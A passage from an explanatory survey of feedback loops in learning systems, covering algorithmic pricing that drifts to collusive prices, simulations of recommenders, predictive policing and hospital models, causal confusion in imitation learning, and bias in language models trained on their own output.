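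Prices that stay above best responses cannot settle below the Nash price, because the firm with the lowest average price would keep raising it. They cannot settle exactly at the Nash price either, because the correlation that had already built up would still be in the data and would push the next prices higher.

A small calculation shows how fast this can happen. Suppose two firms each have ten exploratory prices with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.05. The two sets of prices are exactly uncorrelated, and sales contain no noise. Applying the pricing rule of Baek and colleagues one learning round at a time gives the following values for both firms.

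| Round after exploration | Correlation between the firms' past prices | Estimated slope | Price charged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | −1.00 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.36 | −0.82 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 0.67 | −0.67 | 0.82 |
| 4 | 0.84 | −0.58 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.91 | −0.55 | 0.94 |

The price passes the Nash level of 0.67 in the second round and keeps climbing towards 1. Customers' true sensitivity to a firm's own price is −1 throughout.

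### Where the prices settle

Baek and colleagues also give a formula for the steady price, at which each program keeps choosing the price that it already charges. If all firms have the same average price and the same variance, and every pair of firms has a price correlation of ρ, the estimated slope is −b + cρ and

steady price = a / (2b − c(1 + ρ))

In the two-firm example, this formula gives a slope of −1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = −0.75 and a steady price of 1 / (2 − 0.75) = 0.80 when the correlation is 0.5. No correlation gives the Nash price, and a correlation of 1 gives the monopoly price. For any correlation ρ, firms would reach the same steady price if each deliberately counted its rivals' profits, weighted by ρ, along with its own.

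The wrong slope can persist because the model predicts sales correctly at the price the firm charges. When both firms charge 0.80, each fitted line is 1.2 − 0.75 × price, which correctly predicts sales of 0.60. According to the line, cutting the price to 0.70 would reduce profit from 0.480 to 0.473, but if one firm made the cut alone, its profit would rise to 0.490. The program never tries the cut, so it never collects data that would show the error.

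How high prices end up depends on where the firms explored. Baek and colleagues worked this out for firms that all explore around the same average, in the limit of very small exploratory variation and very long runs.

- If the firms explored below the Nash price, prices climb to the monopoly price, or to the highest price allowed if that is lower.
- If they explored between the Nash and monopoly prices, prices end up where exploration was centred.
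- If they explored above the monopoly price, prices fall to the monopoly price.

The lowest starting prices lead to the highest final prices because they have further to climb, and a long climb together creates more correlation than a short adjustment does. Firms that explored around 0.80 need only a small shared movement to reach a correlation of 0.5, which is enough to keep their prices near 0.80.

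With two firms, the theorem covers a region of starting points that makes up at least a quarter of all possible pairs of average prices. The firms' final prices lie inside this region or on its edge, wherever the firms start. If they later explore again around prices inside the region, the theorem guarantees that the next cycle ends above the Nash price.

With many firms, the answer depends on how similar their starting prices are. If each firm's average starting price were drawn independently from the whole price range, the share of covered starting points would shrink exponentially as firms were added. If the averages cluster in a common band, the chance of a covered start is at least a quarter, and this lower bound rises with the number of firms. Baek and colleagues argue that clustering is realistic because firms tend to base price experiments on recent market prices. In a simulation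 with ten clustered firms and the same a, b and c, the final price averaged 0.758, and 79% of the price bands tested led to an average above the Nash price.

In the theorem, the number of rounds grows without limit, so chance fluctuations cancel out, but in a finite market they can decide the outcome. Baek and colleagues simulated two firms that tried prices around 0.66, just below the Nash price, for 100 rounds and then used the pricing rule for another 9,900. In about a quarter of 2,500 runs, prices stayed near the Nash level. In the rest, they moved close to the monopoly price, although the firms, the customers and the rule were the same in every run.

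Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt had studied this kind of program in 2015, in *Learning and pricing with models that do not explicitly incorporate competition*. They found that prices could get stuck below, at or above the Nash price, depending on the initial history. They showed this by constructing short, noiseless histories that held prices at a chosen level. For levels above the Nash price, the firms' prices had to be positively correlated from the start. Baek and colleagues explained how this correlation can develop from independent prices.

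### A simulated rental market in Boston

The proof assumes identical firms and straight-line demand. To test whether the effect holds without these assumptions, Baek and colleagues simulated the rental of flats in central Boston. They used census survey data to construct 801 representative rentals and 920 representative households. In each round, every household chose one rental or none, following a demand model from a 2024 study of American apartment rents by Calder-Wang and Kim. A household's sensitivity to rent depended on its income.

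Baek and colleagues treated each of the 801 rentals as a separate firm. They set each firm's costs so that the surveyed rents were exactly the Nash rents, which made those rents the benchmark. If all the firms had maximised their total profit together, a typical rent would have been about 25% higher.

In the main experiment, each rental explored for 50 rounds and then used a pricing program for 450. The program fitted a curve rather than a straight line but still ignored all other rents. The researchers centred exploration at levels from 20% below the benchmark to 30% above it. They also tested values of 2% and 10% for both the spread between the rentals' average exploratory rents and the variation in each rental's own rent.

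Final rents were above the benchmark over most of this range in all four combinations. Even the rental at the 10th percentile ended above its benchmark, except when exploration was centred close to the benchmark. Rents rose most when exploration was far from the benchmark on either side, and more steeply on the low side. The effect weakened when the rentals' starting points were more spread out. It also weakened when each rental's own rent varied more, especially if exploration had been above the benchmark.

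In a second experiment, with exploration 20% below or 20% above the benchmark, rents were already above the benchmark after five rounds of using the program, and most of the rise came within the first 50 rounds.

These results make it unlikely that the effect depends on straight lines or identical firms. They are weaker evidence about Boston. The households' preferences come from data, but the landlords' behaviour is invented, and all 801 rentals adopt the same rule at the same time. The benchmark also assumes that the rents in the survey were competitive. Most importantly, the effect was smallest when exploration was centred near existing rents, which is where a cautious landlord would probably experiment. Field data is needed to determine whether pricing programs have raised rents in real cities.

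### When firms keep experimenting

The effect depends on the shared movement of prices being larger than each firm's independent variation. In the ten-price example above, raising the standard deviation of the exploratory prices from 0.05 to 0.15 would lower the correlation after the first round from 0.36 to 0.06, and the price in the fifth round from 0.94 to 0.68. In simulations by Baek and colleagues, more exploratory variation also kept prices closer to the Nash level.

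If the independent variation never stops, the effect can disappear. Light and Wang (2026), in *Conjectural Variations in Competitive Dynamic Pricing*, studied firms that experiment with prices continually. Each firm keeps a central price for a batch of rounds and varies its actual price slightly around it. It then fits a line to that batch alone and moves the central price part of the way towards the price that looks most profitable. Light and Wang proved that if the firms' variations are independent, prices converge to the Nash price, even when no firm observes its rivals. The result requires customers to respond strongly enough to a firm's own price compared with its rivals' prices.

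Separate batches help explain why Light and Wang's result differs from that of Baek and colleagues. In Baek and colleagues' model, the program fits one line to the firm's entire history, including the long period when all prices drifted together. In Light and Wang's model, the central prices stay fixed within each batch, so the shared drift never enters the estimate.

Bias returns if the experiments are correlated. For firms that see only their own prices, Light and Wang measure this correlation with a coefficient A, the covariance of the two firms' price variations divided by the variance of the firm's own. In the two-firm example, A replaces ρ in the formula for the steady price. Suppose each firm switches between a low and a high test price. If a firm's rival uses the high price in 75% of the rounds in which the firm does, and in 25% of the others, A is 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5, and the steady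 price is again 0.80.

Firms would not have to plan this. Light and Wang suggest it could happen when several sellers use the same repricing software, or when a marketplace limits how often programs can update prices, so that many sellers change them at the same times. They cite evidence from Musolff that repricing tools on Amazon often reset prices at night.

A firm can also remove the bias by including its rivals' prices in its demand model. If every firm includes every rival, prices converge to the Nash price even when the experiments are correlated. Including only some rivals can push prices below that level. In Light and Wang's example, small sellers all track one major seller but not each other. Even if everyone's experiments are positively correlated, the small sellers' remaining price movements can be negatively correlated once their models account for the major seller's price. Customers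 then appear more sensitive to price than they are, so prices may end up too low.

Yang, Gao and Wang reached a similar conclusion in *Driven to collusion* (2026). As Baek and colleagues summarise it, continued independent variation leads to Nash prices, and prices rise above that level only if firms also imitate each other.

It is less clear how much experimentation is enough. The standard advice for a single seller is to experiment less over time, so that total experimentation grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Wu and Zeevi (2026), in *Oblivious Learning and Collusive Pricing*, simulated two sellers who ignored each other's prices and followed such a schedule for 10,000 rounds. In three runs with the same settings, prices ended near the competitive level in one, near the collusive level in another and between the two in the third. A schedule with enough experimentation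 for a monopolist can therefore leave prices in a competitive market to chance.

If the sellers instead keep exploring at a constant level, Wu and Zeevi proved that prices converge to the Nash price, though the experiments permanently cost the sellers some revenue. Sellers who include their rivals' prices avoid that loss and earn more than sellers who don't. Wu and Zeevi conclude that firms have an incentive to include rivals' prices and that ignoring those prices does not reliably lead to collusion.

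This is a serious objection to the idea that firms would choose such programs in order to collude, but a weaker one to the mechanism, which requires only that firms use a simple model and rarely experiment. Wu and Zeevi describe Baek and colleagues' results as complementing their own analysis of markets without persistent experimentation.

### Programs that do not estimate demand

Many pricing programs don't fit a demand curve. A bandit program, for example, can treat each possible price as an option and record the profit from each. It doesn't estimate a slope, so a rival's price can't bias that estimate, but correlated exploration can still affect the program.

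*Algorithmic Collusion* (Hansen, Misra and Pai, 2021) studied two sellers that both used UCB, the bandit method that adds a bonus for rarely tried options. When the sellers' revenue had little noise, their programs' price experiments became correlated, and prices rose above the Nash level. UCB makes no random choices, so two identical copies that receive the same results will make the same next choice. If both try a high price at the same time, each records the profit from a high price that its rival matched, and neither gets data on how a high price performs against a lower one.

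*Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (Bichler, Durmann and Oberlechner, 2026) found that this was an exception among bandit programs. The paper studies mean-based algorithms, which almost never choose an option whose average reward is clearly lower than another's. It proves that they converge to the Nash price or to a neighbouring price on the list of allowed prices. The proof covers several standard models of a market with identical sellers, including models with linear demand, and applies to Exp3, a widely used bandit method that chooses partly at random.

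In experiments with four kinds of bandit program, only UCB led to high prices, and only when every seller used the same version of it. Prices quickly moved to the Nash level when different programs competed. UCB also raised prices much less with more than three sellers. The journal version of *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* calls the risk of algorithmic collusion "often overstated".

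That conclusion is well supported for bandit programs, but it doesn't carry over directly to programs that estimate demand. High prices under UCB depend on programs making matching choices, which is harder when there are more sellers or they use different methods. In the Boston simulation, rents rose even with 801 separate firms, because their prices only had to drift in the same direction.

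## Simulations of recommendation, policing and hospital systems

In a simulation, researchers can set every customer's tastes, run the feedback loop and compare the resulting records with those true tastes, which a real shop's log does not contain. Researchers have simulated recommenders, police patrols and hospital models in this way, mostly in settings much simpler than Baek and colleagues' Boston rental market.

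### Recommendations that make users more alike

In *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility*, Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt (2017) simulated a platform that had 100 users and added ten new items each round. Each item had a fixed value to each user. The platform didn't know this value, but users could judge 98% of it, on average, before choosing.

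In every round, each user chose one item that they had not chosen before. They picked the item with the highest appeal, which depended on its place in their list:

appeal = visible value × place^(−0.8)

The top item keeps its full value, the second keeps 57% of its own value and the tenth keeps 16%. A user therefore prefers the tenth item to the first only if it seems more than six times as valuable. The recommender influences what people choose through this discount. Chaney and colleagues chose the discount to approximate measured click rates, and report that their results held with other discounts.

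They compared four ordinary recommenders. One showed everyone the most popular items first. Content filtering matched users with item attributes such as genre, and social filtering relied on the choices of a user's contacts. Matrix factorisation learned a vector for each user and item, like the shop's p_u and q_i. For comparison, a random recommender shuffled the items, and an "ideal" one ranked them by their true value to the user.

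Chaney and colleagues used the Jaccard index to measure how alike two users had become. The index is the number of items both users chose divided by the number at least one chose. If two users have each chosen 20 items and 5 are the same, the index is 5/35, or 0.14. With 10 in common, it is 10/30, or 0.33. The researchers paired each user with the one whose vector in the recommender was most similar, calculated the pair's index, and subtracted the index the same pair would have had under the ideal recommender.

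In the first set of runs, each recommender was trained once, after 50 rounds. Paired users became slightly more alike than under the ideal recommender, then returned to the ideal level. In the second set, each recommender was retrained after every round from the tenth to the hundredth, and paired users became more alike than under the ideal recommender in every case except the random recommender. This excess similarity kept growing with further rounds, without a matching gain in value to the users. Users who lost the most value compared with the ideal also tended to have the most excess overlap with their partners.

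Some of the overlap between two users' histories comes from shared taste. The rest is a correlation induced by the recommender, which places the same items at the top of both users' lists.

### A different way to pair users

Four other researchers at Princeton rebuilt the simulation from its published description and at first got a different result. In *Simulation as Experiment*, Winecoff, Sun and colleagues (2021) explain that they had assumed the pairs should consist of users with the most similar true preferences, which stay the same throughout a run and for every recommender. With these pairs, matrix factorisation and content filtering made users less alike than the ideal recommender did. The two versions of the program differed by one line out of hundreds.

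When Lucherini, Winecoff and colleagues (2021) used the original pairing in *T-RECS*, with 400 runs per recommender, they got results they describe as "qualitatively similar" to the first study's. Chaney and colleagues' finding is therefore reproducible, but it depends on how "alike" is defined.

The likely reason is that the recommender's vectors come from the same choices that the Jaccard index counts. Users with similar vectors receive similar lists, so their choices overlap even if their tastes differ. Users with nearly identical tastes can end up with different vectors, perhaps because of a few early choices, and then receive different lists, which reduces the overlap in what they choose. Pairing users by vector can therefore show more overlap, while pairing them by taste can show less.

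Chaney and colleagues also paired users at random, which avoids the dispute because neither the vectors nor the true preferences determine the pairs. Every recommender except the random one still made users more alike than the ideal one did. The popularity list had the largest effect and content filtering the smallest. This result is stronger evidence than the one for similar pairs that recommendations make a whole population more uniform.

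Some of the other simulations that seem to contradict this result measure something else. Winecoff and colleagues discuss a 2020 simulation by Aridor and co-authors in which recommendations kept individual users from narrowing their choices over time but also made users more like one another. Both can happen because a person can try a wider range of products while everyone else tries the same ones.

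### Popularity that depends on early luck

A feedback loop can also weaken the link between how good an item is and how popular it becomes. Burghardt and Lerman (2021), in *Emergent Instabilities in Algorithmic Feedback Loops*, simulated 4,000 users and 200 items. A "teacher" model held the truth, in the form of each user's chance of accepting each item:

chance of acceptance = β + (1 − β) × match

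Here, match is how well the item suits the user, and β is the chance that the user accepts an item regardless of what it is. When β is 0, a user accepts an item with a match of 0.50 twice as often as one with a match of 0.25. When β is 0.4, the chances are 0.70 and 0.55, so each acceptance is much weaker evidence of the user's taste.

A "student" model, based on matrix factorisation, had to learn these chances. The student began with a random 0.1% of all user-item pairs, or 800 observations, which is about four per item. In each round, the system recommended one item to every user, recorded who accepted it, and retrained the student on all the data so far. It never repeated an item for a user, so after 200 rounds every user had seen every item.

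With only four observations of each, two equally good items can start with very different records. An item with a 25% chance of acceptance has a 32% chance of starting with no acceptances and a 26% chance of starting with two or more. A greedy strategy, which always recommends the item with the highest predicted chance of acceptance, is slow to correct an unlucky start, as in the shop's trial of products A and B.

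Burghardt and Lerman counted how many users had accepted each item after 100 rounds, then correlated these counts between separate runs and with the items' true appeal. Under the greedy strategy, both correlations were much weaker than when the system sometimes recommended a random item, and they weakened as β rose. The same item could be popular in one run and unpopular in another. By default, each run also drew new preferences, which alone could change an item's popularity, but they report that fixed preferences gave much the same results.

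The occasional random recommendations also reduced the student's prediction errors to nearly the level of a purely random strategy, and users accepted more items at any given point than under the greedy strategy. When β varied at random between user-item pairs, however, the gain in acceptances was very slight.

The simulated users can find items only through the recommender, and the order in which they see items does not affect whether they accept them. On a real platform, a good item with an unlucky start could also recover through search engines, friends and advertising, so the instability may be weaker.

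### Choosing a recommender from a log

Chaney and colleagues warned that a test on logged data favours recommenders similar to the one that produced the log. In *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems*, Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis (2020) looked for this problem in real ratings instead of a simulation.

In Simpson's paradox, a trend that holds within each group reverses when the groups are merged. Jadidinejad and colleagues illustrate it with a medical study of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A worked better for both small stones (93% success against 87%) and large stones (73% against 69%). But treatment B looked better over all patients, at 83% against 78%, because doctors had mostly used A on large stones, which were harder to treat.

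In recommender systems, exposure, meaning how often the old system displayed an item, plays the role of stone size. The researchers compared two standard methods, BPR and WMF, on ratings from the film site MovieLens. They scored each method from 0 to 1, with higher scores for ranking the films a user liked nearer the top, and split the films by estimated exposure.

| Part of the test data | Share of ratings | BPR | WMF |
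|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,449 films | 100% | 0.373 | 0.369 |
| 3,445 less exposed films | 99% | 0.339 | 0.350 |
| 4 most exposed films | 1% | 0.695 | 0.418 |

BPR scores higher overall because it does far better on the four popular films. Weighting each group by its share of the ratings puts WMF ahead, at 0.35 against 0.34. This reversal is milder than the kidney-stone one, where treatment A was better in both groups, because WMF is worse for the popular films.

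The MovieLens data can't show which method users would prefer, so the researchers used a set of music ratings from Yahoo!, where 5,400 users had each also rated ten randomly chosen songs. Again, one method (BPR) scored higher on the ordinary log, by 0.270 to 0.266, and another (matrix factorisation) scored higher on the less exposed songs, which made up 92% of the ratings. Matrix factorisation also scored slightly higher on the randomly chosen songs, by 0.172 to 0.169, so ranking the two methods by the ordinary log gave the wrong order.

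Jadidinejad and colleagues ranked 104 models in this way. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between the ordinary test and the test on random songs was 0.62. Weighting the two exposure groups by their shares of the ratings raised it to 0.71. On a smaller data set about coats, the correlation rose from 0.20 to 0.28. When the score counted only the top ten songs, the part of the list that most users see, the correction made almost no difference on the Yahoo! data (0.70 against 0.69).

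The method also estimates exposure from the number of ratings an item received. An item the old system promoted can have as many ratings as one people sought out, so the correction may discount some real popularity.

### Patrols and recorded crime

Police records contain crimes that residents report and crimes that officers discover on patrol. The crimes officers discover depend on where they go, so a program that uses the records to plan the next patrols creates a direct feedback loop.

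Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2018), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, modelled this loop with a Pólya urn, a standard device in probability theory. A simple version has two districts, A and B, and an urn that contains one red ball for A and one blue ball for B. Each day follows the same steps:

1. The program draws a ball at random, which decides the district for that day's patrol, and puts it back.
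2. The patrol looks for crime in that district only.
3. If it discovers a crime, the program adds another ball of the same colour to the urn.

Suppose crime is equally common in districts A and B, and every patrol discovers one crime. The first patrol is equally likely to go to either district. If it goes to A, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, so the next patrol has a two-thirds chance of going to A. After many days, the share of red balls settles at a value that is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. In half of such cities, one district ends up with more than three quarters of the patrols despite having no more crime than the other.

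On each day, the record shows one crime in the patrolled district and none in the other. The correlation between patrols and recorded crime is therefore exactly 1. An analyst who sees only the record would find at least three times as much crime in the heavily patrolled district, and would probably conclude that the program had sent officers to the right place.

A longer history makes the result less extreme. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the final share of patrols in A usually lies between about 30% and 70%. History can also preserve an old imbalance. If past policing left 20 red balls and 10 blue, A's share stays at two thirds on average, however long the loop runs, even though the crime rates are equal.

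If the districts differ even slightly, the patrols eventually all go to the one with more crime, but this can take a very long time. Suppose the urn starts with ten balls of each colour and patrols in B discover 10% fewer crimes than patrols in A. Leaving chance aside, A would receive three quarters of the patrols only after nearly 800,000 discovered crimes. If patrols in A discover twice as many crimes as patrols in B, it would take only about 100. When the difference in crime is small, early luck will therefore matter more over any realistic period than the long-run result.

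Ensign and colleagues found that reports from residents weaken but do not remove the runaway effect. Suppose A has twice as much crime as B. Residents report two crimes a day in A and one in B, and a patrol discovers two more if it goes to A or one more if it goes to B. The reports keep B in the data, but the discovered crimes still overrepresent A because the patrol goes there more often.

| What enters the urn | A's long-run share of patrols |
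|---|---|
| Discovered crimes only | 100% |
| Discovered and reported crimes | 73% |
| Discovered crimes, corrected | 67% |
| *A's true share of crime* | *67%* |

Ensign and colleagues propose changing the prediction program's inputs and leaving the program itself as it is. In the two-district urn, the program can count a discovery in A with a probability equal to B's current share of the balls, and a discovery in B with a probability equal to A's share. If A has 75% of the balls, patrols go there three times as often, but each discovery there is a third as likely to count, so the two effects cancel. If crime is equal, both districts then gain balls at the same rate, and their shares drift back towards one half.

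This requires the police to know how likely each district was to receive a patrol and to keep that likelihood above zero everywhere. It also assumes that a patrol is equally good at discovering crime in both districts. An article from the American Mathematical Society objects that adjusting one algorithm cannot solve the basic problem of predicting from current crime reports. If residents of one district call the police more readily than residents of another, no formula for patrols can correct the difference.

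In 2016, Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied such a loop by running a predictive policing algorithm on drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They compared the places it picked with estimates of where residents used drugs, based on a national health survey. Estimated drug use was spread across much of the city, but recorded drug crime was concentrated in a few neighbourhoods, and the algorithm directed patrols there. When the researchers added crimes to the records wherever the patrols went, the predicted crime in those places rose further.

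Drug offences rarely have a victim who calls the police, so records of them depend on where officers look more than most crime records do. The loop should be weaker for burglary or car theft. Lum and Isaac concluded that predictive policing "is aptly named: it is predicting future policing, not future crime". Their simulation supports this for drug records if extra patrols lead to more recorded crime. They assumed that link and did not measure it, and only field trials can test it.

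### Hospital models that train on their own errors

A policing system's choices determine which crimes enter the data, while a hospital system's predictions can change what happens to the patient. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, simulated a model that predicts which intensive-care patients will die. If clinicians believe a prediction of death, they may give painkillers instead of treatment to a patient who would otherwise have survived. The hospital records the death, and the next model is trained on a case in which the mistaken prediction appears correct.

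If the model makes the opposite mistake and wrongly predicts survival, clinicians treat the patient, who dies anyway, and the record is accurate. Only wrong predictions of death therefore add errors to the data.

The researchers used records of about 31,000 intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, with 47 measurements for each patient, such as heart rate and blood sugar. About 10% of the patients died. The false positive rate, the share of survivors for whom the model predicted death, began at 20%. In each round, whenever the model predicted death for a survivor and the simulated clinician followed the prediction, the program changed that patient's label from survival to death. It then updated the model.

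Of 1,000 patients, about 100 die and 900 survive, and the model wrongly predicts death for 180 of the survivors. If clinicians always follow it, the new data after this first step contain 280 deaths, 180 of them due to the model's errors. Any measurement that led to those errors now correlates more strongly with death than it did in the original records, where those 180 patients survived.

After each update, the researchers reset the model's threshold, the predicted risk above which it predicts death, to bring the false positive rate back to 20%. They set it using data that included the false deaths, as a hospital would have to. On a separate set of patients with correct labels, the false positive rate kept rising over 50 updates. The effect was stronger when the researchers left the threshold alone.

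For logistic regression, the false positive rate rose while the AUC, a common measure of accuracy, stayed stable. The AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to one who survived. The model still ranked patients in roughly the same order, but its cutoff between predicted death and survival became worse, so a hospital that monitored only the AUC would not have detected the problem.

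The feedback loop also changed the best way to update a model. An earlier study of hospital data had recommended retraining on the most recent year, because this adapts fastest when record-keeping changes. With the loop, that was one of the worst options, since the most recent year contained the most false deaths. Keeping the original training data in every update slowed the rise. With the loop running, a random forest trained on the first two years and never updated did better than one updated every year, although yearly updates were better without the loop.

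The rise was also slower when clinicians followed the model only some of the time. In another version, they trusted the model less as its false positive rate on the original training data increased. This helped with one type of model but not with random forests. Their threshold rose so much that they made fewer false predictions on the old data, so clinicians' trust did not fall even though the models did worse on new patients.

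Adam and colleagues also tried removing suspect records before each update. Dropping every new patient the model had predicted would die came closest to an unattainable benchmark that removed exactly the false deaths. But it also improved the AUC when there was no feedback loop, so some of the benefit may be specific to this data set.

The paper describes its study as a "worst-case analysis". In the simulated data, every patient who would otherwise have survived dies if the clinician accepts a prediction of death, which is far harsher than ordinary care. A useful model could also cause the opposite error. If its warnings lead to treatment that saves patients, the records will show high-risk patients surviving, and the next model may learn that their symptoms are harmless. The direction of the bias depends on how clinicians respond to a warning, and the simulation sets that response in advance.

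### Sufficient causes and unknown frequencies

Winecoff and colleagues compare simulations of this kind with Thomas Schelling's model of segregated neighbourhoods. Schelling's model shows that one simple preference among residents is enough to produce segregation, even though almost nothing in the model resembles a real city. The urn model similarly shows that patrols can produce unequal records without any difference in crime or prejudice in the program, so unequal records alone are not evidence of either.

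Predicting what will happen in a particular place requires a simulation calibrated with measurements from that place. In the 1950s, for example, American army engineers built a hydraulic model of San Francisco Bay to test a proposed dam, and calibrated it with measurements from the bay. The hospital simulation only partly does this, because it uses data from real patients but the clinicians' behaviour is invented, like that of the landlords in the Boston rental simulation.

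How often these loops occur and how strong they are depends on quantities that the researchers set by hand, such as how much users favour the top of a list, how many crimes residents report and how often clinicians follow a prediction. Researchers have to measure these quantities in real systems, because running a simulation more times only makes its average more precise.

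## Experiments on imitation learners and language models

Designers specified how the simulated users and clinicians would behave, but nobody specifies in advance what a neural network will learn from its data. Researchers can plant a correlation in the training data of a real learning program and measure what happens to it. They have run such controlled experiments on imitation learners, which copy an expert's actions, and on language models that train on their own text.

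### The brake light and the copied action

The simplest form of imitation learning is behavioural cloning. The program receives a record of what an expert observed and did at each moment, and learns to predict the action from the observation. The expert's actions change what the expert observes next, so the record contains correlations caused by the expert's behaviour.

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) illustrates the problem with two identical networks that learn to drive from the same recordings. One receives a view of the road and the dashboard, while the other receives the same view with the dashboard covered. A dashboard light comes on when the human driver brakes. Braking lasts for many video frames, so when the light is on in the recordings, the driver is almost always still braking. The first network can therefore predict braking from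 the light and ignore a pedestrian in the road.

The feedback loop closes when the network takes over the driving. The lamp comes on only after the network itself has braked. Since the network brakes only when the lamp is on, it never starts braking. The second network has less information but drives well, because the pedestrian is the best remaining predictor of braking.

The previous moment is the confounder. If a pedestrian made the driver brake a moment ago, that braking turned on the lamp, and the pedestrian is probably still there to make the driver keep braking. The lamp and braking are therefore correlated in any new recording of human driving, so a test on such recordings can't expose the mistake. An intervention such as switching the lamp on by hand would expose it, because the human driver would not brake in response.

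The car example is only an illustration, but de Haan and colleagues also tested the idea on five standard tasks: driving a car up a hill, controlling a one-legged robot and playing three Atari games. They added the expert's previous action to what the network observed. In the games, it appeared as a small number on the screen. Control networks had the same design and trained on the same demonstrations, but without the previous action. Both kinds of network predicted the expert's actions almost perfectly on demonstrations held back from training. The control networks approached the expert's score as the number of demonstrations grew. The networks that saw the previous action needed many more demonstrations to do as well, or never did. In Pong, the network that saw the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately than the control network but played worse.

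The added information was unnecessary in these tasks, but a real driver needs some history, for instance to judge speed. De Haan and colleagues therefore also reproduce another team's results for cars in the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*. One version of the driving program received the car's recent positions and the other did not. Perplexity measures prediction error, so lower values are better.

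| Measure | With history | Without history |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-back driving | 0.83 | 0.99 |
| Distance driven, relative to the car without history | 54% | 100% |
| Interventions | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Collisions | 6.5 | 3.4 |

The car with history again predicted better but drove worse. The number of collisions varied widely, with standard deviations of 5.7 and 2.6. The original team did not test why history made the driving worse, so the result fits the brake-light explanation but does not prove it.

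Wen, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories*, looked for the cause more directly. They suspected that a program with access to the recent past learns to repeat the expert's last action. Suppose a recording shows a car that waits at a red light for 60 frames and then drives for 40. The rule "do what you did in the last frame" predicts 98 of the 99 later actions correctly. It fails only when the light turns green, so a car that followed it would never set off.

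The experiments used six simulated robots. Each snapshot gave the programs the positions of a robot's joints but not their speeds, which the programs also needed. A program can work out the speeds from two successive snapshots, but it can also work out the previous action. The table shows average scores, where higher is better.

| Robot | One snapshot | Two snapshots | Two snapshots with Wen and colleagues' remedy | Expert |
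|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 1,300 | 1,750 | 2,150 | 2,348 |
| Half-cheetah | −38 | 820 | 1,250 | 1,336 |
| Hopper | 275 | 293 | 1,086 | 1,780 |
| Humanoid | 587 | 565 | 671 | 4,963 |
| Reacher | −79 | −64 | −54 | −10 |
| Walker | 363 | 592 | 1,296 | 2,428 |

The second snapshot helped in five of the six tasks, so extra information doesn't always make an imitation learner worse. The snapshot contained both a useful signal and a shortcut, and in these tasks the signal usually helped more than the shortcut hurt.

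The shortcut still hurt the learners' performance. Wen and colleagues trained a separate network to predict each robot's next action from its previous nine. For the hopper, the prediction error was eight times smaller for the imitation learner than for the expert, so the learner's actions were far more predictable from its earlier ones. Across the six tasks, the most predictable learners tended to fall furthest short of the expert, and some half-cheetah robots never began to move.

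The remedy adds a second network, trained to predict the previous action from the first network's internal summary of the snapshots. Training penalises the first network when the second succeeds, except where the current action already reveals the previous one. For the hopper, this part of the remedy alone raised the score from 293 to 683, even though it made the error on held-back demonstrations about ten times larger. Choosing between the two programs by their error on expert data would therefore have selected the one with the lower score.

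New data from situations the learner itself caused can also break the link. In a method called DAgger, the learner acts, and the expert then says what to do in the states the learner reached. With 1,000 of these answers, several of the robots came close to the expert's score.

A newer kind of learner can have the opposite problem. *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (Torne et al., 2025) studied diffusion policies, which produce an action by gradually removing noise from a random starting point. It found that these policies often made too little use of the connection between past and future actions, and that also training them to predict past actions improved their performance. Hiding the past from the learner would therefore be the wrong remedy for some robots.

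### When self-training keeps bias within limits

The imitation learners above trained on an expert's data and encountered the effects of their own actions only after training. Language models can also encounter their own effects during training. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) uses "self-improvement" for a process in which a model keeps improving its abilities without continuous human supervision, with each round building on earlier results. Such feedback can also arise by accident when a developer collects training text from the web that includes an earlier model's output.

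In *Data Feedback Loops*, Taori and Hashimoto (2023) asked under what conditions such a process keeps a bias from growing. In their main example, people post photographs online, and some let a program add the tags. The program's next version trains on all the tags so far. Suppose two thirds of the women photographed in hospital clothing are nurses, the rest are doctors, and nothing in the pictures tells them apart. A program that always picks the most likely tag will label them all nurses. If it tags as many new photographs as there were old ones, the share of "nurse" tags rises from 67% to 83%. A program that picks "nurse" at random two thirds of the time makes more mistakes on individual photographs but keeps the share at 67%.

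This matches the arithmetic of retraining, in which point predictions strengthened a correlation and realistic noise preserved it. Taori and Hashimoto turned the contrast into a general limit. They call a training method uniformly faithful if the bias in a model's outputs differs from the bias in its training data by at most a small amount δ, whatever labels the data contain. In each round, people add m labelled examples and the model adds k. Taori and Hashimoto proved that the model's bias then never differs from the bias in the original human data by more than

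(m + k) / m × δ

however many rounds follow. To see where the formula comes from, let b be the model's excess bias after many rounds. By then, nearly a fraction k / (m + k) of the data comes from models and carries that excess, while the human labels carry none. The next model adds at most δ to the bias in its data, so

b ≤ δ + k / (m + k) × b

Solving for b gives the limit. If δ is 2 percentage points and people supply half of the new labels, the bias can grow by at most 4 points. If they supply a tenth, it can grow by up to 20 points, and if they supply none, there is no limit.

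A model that samples its outputs at random, in the proportions it has learned, will have a small δ if it has learned those proportions well. A model that always chooses the most likely output can have a large δ even if it has learned them well. In the hospital example, this choice produces a δ of 33 points, which makes the limit too loose to rule anything out. Some image classifiers behave like samplers even though they always give their top choice. When they fit their training data perfectly and can't tell two kinds of image apart, their answers across many images can reproduce the proportions in the data.

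Taori and Hashimoto tested the theory on three tasks. In a standard image-classification task with unequal classes, the bias stayed stable. In a task where the program described who was doing what in a photograph, δ was large from the start and gender bias rose rapidly. In the third task, language models completed prompts from a collection of toxic text, and their output became more toxic and repetitive over the rounds. Random sampling was much more stable than beam search, which looks for the most probable sentence. Deliberately overfitting the language model to its training data made beam search more stable, as the findings on image classifiers would suggest.

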